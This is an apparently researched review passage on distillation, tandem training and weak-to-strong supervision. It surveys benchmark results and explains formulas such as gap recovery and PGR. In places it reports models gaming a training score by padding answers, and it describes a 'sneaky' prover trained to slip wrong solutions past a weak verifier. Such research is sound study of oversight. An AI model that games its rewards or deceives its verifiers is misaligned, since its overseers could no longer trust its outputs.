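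| MATH-500 | 71.0% / 82.6% | 76.2% / 82.2% | 77.0% / 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.1% / 93.3% | 89.4% / 92.9% | 92.0% / 94.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% / 16.7% | 11.6% / 18.9% | 14.8% / 21.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% / 60.8% | 52.8% / 61.7% | 53.5% / 67.5% |

Ordinary RLVR slightly lowered the majority score on MATH-500 and GSM8K, while the transfer reward raised it on all four benchmarks. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more robust reasoning, since a partial solution that another model can complete is less likely to depend on a lucky continuation. Some differences are small, however. The 3.2-point improvement over RLVR in single answers on the 2024 AIME equals about one of the test's 30 problems.

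These scores are for the senior working alone, so they don't measure the junior's uplift. The reward formula also has no term to discourage the early answers that inflated some scores in Roytburg and colleagues' tests. If the answer appears a quarter of the way through, the junior can copy it wherever the cut falls.

Studies differ on whether a strong model performs worse alone after being trained to work with a weaker one. In chess, the best partners for Maia were far weaker than Leela when playing alone. Tandem RLVR had no clear effect on the senior's solo score, and Lee and colleagues' method improved it. One reason may be that Leela was already far stronger than any human player, so adapting to a weak partner mostly meant giving up good moves. The language models still had a lot to learn about the problems, and the senior may also be less likely to make mistakes in a partial solution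 that a weaker model can complete.

In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for the opposite purpose. They train a small model to alternate segments of reasoning with a frozen copy of itself, which always writes the final answer. After training, the small model guides larger ones, including models from other families, so a company could avoid the expense of running reinforcement learning on the large model. This tests whether a strong model can use what a weak one has learned, so it has little bearing on whether a weak model could follow a strong one.

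None of these experiments involved people. The tandem researchers would like to train seniors with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, as the Maia engines do in chess. They think the main obstacle is the lack of comparable models for general language tasks. A model that solves as many mathematics problems as a typical student may still make different mistakes and understand different explanations. The chess results suggest that a senior trained with the wrong kind of partner could lose its advantage.

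## Experiments in which smaller models are trained on stronger models' reasoning

Distillation trains a smaller model (the student) on the reasoning of a stronger one (the teacher), which stays fixed. In tandem training, by contrast, the strong model is the one that changes. After distillation, the student has to solve new problems without the teacher's help, so a higher score than before means it has acquired some of the teacher's ability.

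### Two forms of distillation

In the simpler form, the teacher writes solutions to many problems, and researchers usually keep those with correct answers. The student learns to predict this text one token at a time. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ log p_t(y_t), summed over the tokens of the teacher's solution

Here y_t is the teacher's token at position t, and p_t(y_t) is the probability the student gives it, given the problem and the teacher's earlier tokens. The student is trained only to continue the teacher's text, but in a test it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

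On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the solutions. The teacher then scores every token:

score_t = log q_t(y_t) − log p_t(y_t)

Now y_t is the student's token, and q_t(y_t) is the probability the teacher gives it at that point. Suppose the student writes "Hence", which it gave a probability of 40% and the teacher gives 10%. The score is log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39, so training makes "Hence" less likely there. A token to which the student gave 20% and the teacher gives 60% scores log 3 = +1.10 and becomes more likely. In GRPO, all the tokens in a solution share one advantage, which depends on the final answer. On-policy distillation scores each token separately and doesn't need the correct answer. It does need the teacher's probabilities, whereas a student can learn from any model's written solutions without them.

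### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek used the simpler form. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the company trained six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and gave them no reinforcement learning of their own. It also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to one model, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps. These are the results, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison:

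| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
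| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 79.8% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every benchmark, and by more than 25 points on AIME. But the distilled model benefited from the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already run on a far larger model, so distillation isn't a substitute for reinforcement learning.

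The students must have learned something that R1's later training added, not only what they could get from copying a bigger model. Four of the six students scored at least 55% on AIME, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but is not a reasoning model, scored 39.2%.

With majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer to each problem, the 7B student got 25 of the 30 AIME problems right and R1 got 26. On single answers, the student was 24 percentage points behind. The 1.5B student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but clearly lost to it in science and programming.

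In early runs, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to small models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The distilled 7B model still scored far higher, although it may have started from a different version of Qwen.

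### When long traces are too hard to learn from

A month after DeepSeek's report, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that small students often learned more from simpler teachers. They trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 problems from MATH. Some students learned from the long traces of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often reconsiders its steps. Others learned from the short solutions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size and family. In a second comparison both teachers were ordinary models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

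| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
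| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did worse when trained on long traces than on short ones, by up to 7 points. Every larger student did better with long traces, by up to 14 points. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. These results compare two kinds of training, so they don't show that long traces made a student worse than it was before training.

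Neither teacher in the comparison of large and small teachers was a reasoning model, so the comparison concerns strong models in general. The effect there is also weaker, since only the three smallest students did better with the 3B teacher, and for the 1.5B student the difference was less than a point.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned from long traces and did very well, which seems to conflict with the learnability gap. One obvious difference is that DeepSeek used more than 100 times as many examples. The student's background also matters, since Li, Yue and colleagues found a smaller gap for a 1.5B model that already specialized in mathematics, and a larger one for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. They also found that the tokens whose probabilities changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". A student with too few examples or too little background may pick up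 the habit of reconsidering without learning to do it well.

As a remedy, the researchers mixed the two kinds of training data, using one long trace for every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 from short solutions alone and 40.3 from long ones alone. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 35.1, 33.1 and 32.5. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion produced similar gains. The improvement over short solutions alone is only 2 or 2.5 points, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers compared different proportions on the same average score.

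*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews several other, later ways of matching traces to students, including training on gradually longer and harder examples and using interpolated teachers, which lie between two existing models. Students of interpolated teachers typically do best at an intermediate setting. The review also cites evidence that even a little long data can make small students much worse, so a one-to-four mixture may not be safe for every student.

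The model that writes the traces matters as well as their length. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that R1's long traces made better training data than QwQ's, and that Qwen students gained more from QwQ's traces than Llama students did. Alibaba built QwQ on a Qwen model, so the second result is another sign that models make better use of text from related models, as they did when continuing traces in Roytburg and colleagues' tests.

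### When a stronger teacher fails to help

On-policy distillation might seem to solve the problem of unsuitable traces, because the student never has to imitate text that it would not have written. Yet Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a stronger teacher can still be useless. Their student was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was that same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL. They measured progress as

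gap recovery rate = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

The student closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL but gained nothing from the 7B model. Li, Zuo and colleagues attribute this difference to how the teachers were trained. DeepSeek had trained the 7B model on the same data and in the same way as the student, so the researchers think its higher score reflected a better fit to familiar material and the student had nothing new to learn from it.

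To test this, they replaced the 7B teacher with a version that had received further reinforcement learning, and the 1.5B student now improved substantially. The same happened with a 1.7B Qwen student when they compared a 4B Qwen teacher before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Unlike most of the evidence on weaker readers, these comparisons isolate the effect of the extra reinforcement learning, because the teacher is the same model with and without it. They show that the smaller students could learn what that training added.

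The researchers also reversed the roles, with JustRL as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher, and JustRL lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the 7B model, even though that model had scored slightly higher than JustRL. On-policy distillation pulls a student toward the teacher's way of reasoning whether or not this helps, because the training score doesn't depend on whether answers are correct.

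The researchers give two conditions for success. The teacher should offer the student new ability, and the two models should already reason in similar ways. The researchers measured this similarity by how many of the models' 16 most likely next tokens coincide. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a 4B base model trained with GRPO than from Alibaba's finished 4B model, though the two teachers had similar scores. The GRPO teacher's predictions overlapped more with the student's from the start.

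In a successful run, the overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%. The shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of both models' probability, and training on them alone gave nearly the full benefit. Training mostly changed the student's probabilities among continuations that were already likely. *Sparse but Critical* found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning itself, where the trained model's choice was usually among the base model's top three.

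*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared students with the untrained base model at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The students did much better with 64 attempts or fewer, but the base model roughly caught up as the number of attempts grew. On-policy distillation therefore looks much like RLVR in the dispute over whether training adds abilities that the base model lacks.

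### Disagreement about why teachers fail

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The strongest of them, a 4B model trained with GRPO, taught the student worst, and the student's accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed near 2% with it. The best teacher was a 1.7B model trained with GRPO. This seems to contradict Li, Zuo and colleagues, who found that a 4B GRPO teacher worked well with the same student. A likely explanation is that the successful 4B teacher had started from a base model, as the student did, while the one that failed seems to have started from Alibaba's finished model. The two groups also used different training problems.

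The explanations are harder to reconcile. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how well a teacher's scores separate right from wrong:

informativeness = average score of correct solutions − average score of incorrect solutions

This was negative for the failing 4B teacher, so it was steering the student toward wrong solutions. But Li, Zuo and colleagues found that their failing 7B teacher scored a correct student solution above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. They suggest, but have not verified, that the failing teacher's scores for different tokens may have pulled the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out. Different failures may well have different causes, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) lists other proposed ones, such as unreliable guidance on text that the teacher would never have written.

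A student can also raise its average score without solving more problems. For example, if a wrong solution has 100 tokens with an average score of −1, adding 900 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.1. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw some students pad their answers until they hit the length limit, while others learned to write a safe opening and stop. Limiting extreme token scores prevented both behaviors.

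Training is also harder when the student's solutions are long. Li, Zuo and colleagues got the best results with limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, and in the longest setting the instability began at the ends of solutions and spread backward. They then had the teacher finish solutions that the student had begun. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. The teacher became less able to improve on the student's work as that work got longer, although the researchers used only very long student solutions, many of which may already have been beyond repair.

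Two remedies helped in the experiments. Training the student first on 200,000 of the teacher's written solutions brought the two models closer before on-policy distillation began. Using problems from the teacher's own training, worded in the same way, also helped, but it made the student's outputs less varied. All the experiments were in mathematics.

### Learning from a teacher that gets the answer wrong

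If the student were learning particular solutions, a teacher that can't solve the training problems should be of little use. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested this with on-policy distillation. For each student they chose two teachers and collected 7,000 problems that both had solved and 7,000 that both had failed, judging by one attempt each. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

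| Student (score before) | Teacher | Trained on problems both teachers failed | Trained on problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B (25.5) | JustRL-1.5B | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B (25.5) | DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (13.0) | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (13.0) | Qwen3-8B | 14.2 | 13.2 |

The teachers with extra reinforcement learning helped even on problems they had failed to solve themselves, while the other teachers barely helped, even on problems they had solved. The 1.7B student doubled its score with a teacher half the size of the one that had failed to help it. The student must have learned something more general than the solutions.

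Yang, Tang and colleagues think that much of what the student learns from the teacher is where to be uncertain about the next token. A model is nearly certain of the next token at some points in a solution, while at others several continuations are plausible. They measured this uncertainty (entropy) at every token and calculated how closely the student's pattern followed the teacher's. In successful runs, the patterns became more alike as the student improved. In failing runs, they were already similar and stayed that way.

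The researchers built artificial teachers to test whether this pattern matters in itself. They kept one teacher's preferences among tokens but changed its certainty at each point to match another teacher's. Giving a teacher the pattern of a successful one was enough to improve the student. The similarity of the patterns before training also identified the best teacher for both students, but two students are too few to establish a rule.

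A person reading a finished solution would miss most of what a student model learns from the teacher's probabilities. The text shows which word the teacher chose, but not how likely it was to choose others.

### Teachers rewarded for explaining

In all these experiments, the teachers had learned to solve problems, and teaching was a by-product. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, instead trained a model specifically to teach. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher receives both the problem and its solution, and has to write an explanation that leads from one to the other. A student model then reads the explanation, and its predictions determine the reward:

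understanding = average of log p_t over the solution's tokens + α × the lowest such value

leap = average of KL_t over the explanation's tokens + α × the highest such value

reward = understanding − λ × leap

Here p_t is the probability the student gives to a token of the correct solution, given the problem and the explanation. KL_t is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions for a token of the explanation, where only the teacher is given the solution. The constants α and λ set the weights.

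Without the second part, the teacher could state the solution outright. Suppose its explanation of how to count the divisors of 360 began with "The answer is 24". The understanding term would be high because the student could then predict the solution easily. But the leap term would also be high, because a teacher that has seen the answer would assign "24" a much higher probability at that point than a student that hasn't. The score includes the worst value as well as the average so that many easy steps can't offset one impossible step.

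The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Cetin and colleagues used its explanations of up to 17,000 mathematics and programming problems to train students, and compared them with students that had learned from R1's traces for the same problems after another model had tidied them up. These are average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond:

| Training data | 7B student, 1,000 examples | 7B student, 17,000 examples | 32B student, 1,000 examples | 17,000 examples, 32B student |
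|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| R1's traces, tidied | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| The 7B teacher's explanations | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

A small teacher that was given the solutions therefore did at least as well as a model nearly 100 times its size that had to find them. The advantage is clearer with 1,000 examples than with 17,000, where it is slight and amounts to one AIME problem out of 30 for each student. Neither 7B student came close to DeepSeek's, which was trained on 800,000 samples and scored 55.5% on AIME, compared with 23.3% for the best here.

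In a comparison closer to ordinary RLVR, Cetin and colleagues trained the same 7B model with rewards for correct answers, used its traces to train a fresh copy, and then gave that copy reinforcement learning as well. The copy averaged 38.6, slightly below the original model's 39.2. It averaged 43.9 when GPT-4.1-mini had rewritten the traces first, and 50.5 with the specialized teacher's explanations. The presentation of a trace evidently affects how much a student can learn from it. But reinforcement learning alone raised the original model's average only to 40.8, so a teacher trained that way probably had little to teach.

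To check the reward, the researchers also had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem before its reinforcement learning. They ranked the explanations by reward and trained 16 students, one on the explanations at each rank. The students' scores followed the ranking closely (a correlation above 0.89). Training on the top-ranked explanations alone gave 90% of the improvement that R1's traces had given. Much of the benefit therefore comes from showing the teacher the solution and choosing its best explanation, which doesn't require training the teacher further.

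These results suggest that one model could find an answer, however obscurely, and another could explain it. The explanation would not record how the first model found the answer, so it would be of little use to someone monitoring that model, but this may not matter to someone who wants to learn the method. However, the student model that determined the reward was as large as the teacher, so the experiment doesn't test explanations tailored to a much weaker reader.

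### Rewarding solutions that another model can finish

Lee and colleagues' transfer reward also changes what the strong model writes, but that model still has to solve the problem itself. During the strong model's training, Lee and colleagues tracked its scores and how well the smaller frozen model did when it read the first 70% of each solution.

Late in ordinary RLVR, the reader became less successful, although the strong model's own accuracy remained stable. This is one of the few measurements that test a weaker reader as a single model goes through RLVR. It supports the concern that the reward does nothing to keep reasoning usable once usable reasoning no longer benefits the model, but it covers only one model and one reader. With the transfer reward, the reader's success kept growing. At the end of training, the reader completed more solutions correctly than with ordinary RLVR at every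 cutoff from 10% to 90% of the way through.

The strong model's own improvement is less general than the results with Qwen suggested. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B instead, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 45.0% with the transfer reward and 50.0% with ordinary RLVR. The transfer reward gave higher accuracy only when the final answer was chosen by a vote among many answers, at 59.2% against 58.6% with 16 answers and 63.4% against 59.8% with 64. The Qwen model also did worse when its reader was a Llama model, scoring 74.0% instead of 77.0%. Writing for a reader from another model family may reduce the strong model's accuracy in a way that writing for a smaller model from its own family does not.

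### Learning from traces and following them

Successful distillation shows that a smaller model can learn much of what reinforcement learning adds, but it is much weaker evidence that the student could follow the teacher's reasoning. In on-policy distillation, the student is never trained on text the teacher wrote, so the method could work even if the teacher's own reasoning traces were unreadable.

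Student models that learn from written traces train on a great many of them. A person who read one of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples every minute, for eight hours a day, would need about four and a half years to finish. A capable student needs far fewer. Cetin and colleagues' 32B student rose from 26.7% to 60.0% on AIME after training on 1,000 explanations, which suggests that it already had most of the necessary skills. A few examples seem to help much less with the small models that need the most help. In either case, training adjusts the student's parameters after each batch of text, which is very different from a person understanding one argument.

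A model can also follow reasoning that it can't easily learn to produce. Roytburg and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B as one of two weak readers and found that longer traces were generally easier to continue. But when Li, Yue and colleagues trained the same model, it learned less from long traces than from short ones. A model continuing a trace benefits from the steps already written, while a student model working alone has to write every step itself and has more chances to make a mistake in a longer solution.

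The best traces for training a model therefore aren't necessarily the easiest for another model to continue or the clearest to a person. To test whether a student learns more from traces it can follow, one could have it try to continue each of a teacher's traces before training, then train one copy of the student on the traces it could finish and another on those it couldn't. If both copies improved equally, the student would have learned as much from the traces it couldn't follow as from those it could.

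## How the question bears on weak-to-strong supervision

In distillation and joint work, a strong model helps a weaker one, whereas in weak-to-strong supervision the weaker party judges the strong model's work. Whether the weaker party can use the strong model's reasoning matters for supervision when a solution has to be followed in order to be judged. A supervisor who can't follow the reasoning may reward wrong solutions, and training would then make such solutions more common.

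In much of the research, however, the supervisor never sees the strong model's reasoning.

### Labels from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, using small models in place of people to supervise large ones. All the models were from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels, some of which were wrong. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling for what it could learn.

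Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the large model covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the task is to answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor gets 60 right, and the ceiling is 80. After training on the supervisor's labels, the large model gets 58 of those 60 right and copies 28 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes. It disagrees with the supervisor on the other 12 and gets them right, since there are only two possible answers. Its score is 58 + 12 = 70, and PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 50%. If it had copied all the supervisor's answers, PGR would have been zero.

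Dividing a junior's uplift by the difference between the two solo scores gives a fraction of the same form as performance gap recovered (PGR). But PGR measures the strong model's performance, so a high value doesn't mean that the supervisor understands anything the strong model does.

Burns and colleagues expected a large model to reject some of its supervisor's mistakes because it already knows a lot about many tasks from pretraining, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, the largest models often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. The worst results came from predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the task closest to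 how companies actually train chatbots. The large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

The researchers improved the language results by also rewarding the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, results improved with a series of intermediate-sized models, each labelling examples for the next, though neither method worked in every setting.

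In all these tasks, the supervisor labelled a sentence, a chess position or a pair of chatbot replies. It read none of the strong model's reasoning, so illegible reasoning couldn't have made the labelling harder. The large models had also only been pretrained, so the results are evidence about strong models in general, not about RLVR.

Later work supports the emphasis on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of intermediate versions of open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The strong models failed to surpass their supervisors early in pretraining, but began to do so fairly abruptly as pretraining continued.

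### Rewards that are often wrong

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied RLVR with an unreliable answer key. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, so the reward favoured a mistake the model was already inclined to make.

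Most models learned about as well with up to 30% of the answers wrong as they did with a correct key. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the answers were wrong. The Llama models did noticeably worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did the Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones, which makes a tolerance of 70% less encouraging for weak supervisors. If a model improves with a mostly wrong answer key, much of the improvement probably comes from abilities it already had, and the supervisor may have contributed little.

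The researchers also tried training models without an answer key. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers gave lasting gains only to Qwen models that specialized in mathematics. Rewarding it for confidence made performance collapse in every setting.

To find out why some models failed, Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether each trace was consistent with its answer and contained the information needed to justify it. They call this faithfulness, and it is close to the sufficiency that Yu and colleagues measured. In mathematics, Llama reached high rewards faster than Qwen, but far fewer of its correct answers followed from its stated reasoning. It had apparently memorized many of the answers. In science, most correct answers from all the models had faithful reasoning, so the researchers had to combine faithfulness with a measure of how varied the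 faithful solutions were to explain the differences between models.

They then tried to repair Llama before reinforcement learning by training a version with 3 billion parameters on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or final solutions alone. When RLVR used only eight problems, or used majority votes as the reward, the model improved substantially only if it had trained on full traces. When 70% of the answers used in RLVR were wrong, the traces helped only if the model had also had extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The traces contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions, so some of their advantage may come from the extra text.

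These results connect good reasoning with successful weak supervision, but the reward came from an answer key, and no supervisor read the reasoning. A model whose steps lead to its answers presumably learns a method it can reuse instead of memorizing the answers. So even if models with clear reasoning turn out to be easier to supervise, that may have nothing to do with the supervisor's ability to read that reasoning.

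### Choosing which labels to trust

A weak supervisor's labels are more useful if someone can tell which are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network that takes the weak model's internal activations at the last token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They kept the labels with the highest estimates and trained the strong model on those.

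In this table, "random labels" means an unfiltered selection of the weak model's labels, and the last column uses the same number of examples with correct labels:

| Task and models | Weak model | Strong model before training | Random labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
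| AIME, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the strong model's own starting point:

recovery = (score after training − score before) / (score with correct labels − score before)

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, filtered labels recovered (87.1 − 79.4)/(87.0 − 79.4), or about 101%, and random labels recovered 87%. These percentages are measured from the strong model's accuracy before it saw any labels, 79.4%. PGR is measured from the weak model's 52.6%, so the strong model would have a PGR of 78% before it saw any labels. PGR can therefore be high even when the supervisor contributed very little, and the two kinds of percentage aren't comparable.

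The filter made a large difference for OLMo on general knowledge but added only 0.6 points on AIME, where random labels had already produced most of the gain. In that experiment, the strong model was trained through GRPO with the weak model's answers as the answer key. About 31% of the answers that passed the filter were wrong, an error rate well within the range that Qwen models tolerated in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

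The result was most surprising in chess, where the small Qwen model solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles. About 95% of the labels that the filter kept were still correct, and training the strong model on them worked better than training it on correct labels for other puzzles, which gave a score of 39.9%. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the same puzzles and replaced the remaining wrong moves with the official solutions, the strong model still scored 43.6%. It scored slightly higher with the weak model's own moves, apparently because some moves that the dataset counts as wrong are good alternatives.

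The researchers then built a chain in which each newly trained Qwen model labelled puzzles for the next larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model at the end scored 48.2%, compared with 40.0% when trained on correct labels. OLMo did much worse on chess, as the table shows.

The method needs some correct answers to train the filter, though they can come from easier problems. For AIME, the researchers trained the filter on ordinary competition problems. The filter worked poorly when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Like the labelling experiments by Burns and colleagues, the method never uses the strong model's reasoning, and the filter examines only the weak model.

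A theoretical paper explains why a supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that learn by linear methods and have their errors measured by squared distance. In their main case, with a single supervisor,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce

A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. Suppose A is 1. One supervisor has an error of 5, but the student can reproduce only 1 of it, so the student ends with an error of 2. Another supervisor has an error of 3, but the student can reproduce all of it and ends with an error of 4, so the less accurate supervisor is the better teacher. Large language models don't learn linearly, so this explains what can happen but doesn't predict what they will do. It is still a reason to ask which mistakes a supervisor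 would pass on, as well as how many it makes. A supervisor misled by fluent but wrong solutions would make systematic mistakes, which may be easy for a strong model to learn.

### A weak model that reads the strong model's text

On-policy reverse distillation uses a weak model to train a strong one on the strong model's own solutions. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) start with a small model that has already had reinforcement learning. Ordinary on-policy distillation would pull a larger student toward the small model's predictions, and so toward its limitations. The researchers instead use only the change that reinforcement learning made to those predictions.

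The student writes a solution, and an automatic checker marks it. This gives the usual GRPO update for each token, which is a direction g in which to change the student's predictions. Two versions of the small model, from before and after its reinforcement learning, then process the same text. The difference between their predictions gives another direction, d, scaled to length 1. The student's update becomes

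new update = g + λ(d · g)d

Here d · g measures how far g points along d, and λ is normally 0.5. For example, if d = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8), then d · g is 0.6 and the new update is (0.9, 0.8). If g were (−0.6, 0.8), the new update would be (−0.9, 0.8). The method strengthens the part of the update that lies along the small model's direction, whether that part points the same way or the opposite way. The checker still determines which way the student moves, so the student can surpass its teacher.

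The first two rows of this table give fixed scores, and the others are averages over five points during training:

| Model or training method | Mathematics | Logic and algorithm puzzles | Programming | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| GRPO alone | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
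| GRPO with distillation | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

In mathematics, the teacher had 4 billion parameters and the student 8 billion. The scores are averages over training, so a method scores higher if it learns faster or reaches a higher final level. Still, a teacher can help even if it does poorly on the task itself. On one kind of logic puzzle, a teacher that solved 29% guided a student to about 88%.

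Illegible reasoning could interfere with this method, because the small teacher model has to make predictions about text that the stronger student wrote. If that text is unlike anything the teacher would produce, the teacher's direction may carry no useful information. Park and colleagues found that d and g became closer to perpendicular as training went on, so the teacher influenced the student less and less. They conclude that the student was increasingly making improvements that the teacher's training had not captured. The student's text might also have become less like the teacher's, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations. A teacher that predicts the text poorly could slow the student's learning, but the checker prevents it from reversing the direction of an update.

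The checker is also the main limitation. The method has nothing to strengthen when all the student's attempts at a problem receive the same mark, and it doesn't apply to work that no program can mark.

### Prover–verifier games

When there is no checker, the supervisor may have to read the solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model (the prover) to write solutions that a much weaker model (the verifier) could judge. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation as the prover. The task was school mathematics with known answers.

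Kirchner and colleagues trained the models in rounds. In each round, they first trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a new prover by reinforcement learning, assigning it either a helpful or a sneaky role for each problem. The prover had to write a solution that the verifier would accept, a correct one in the helpful role and an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The next verifier trained partly on these solutions, so a trick that had worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

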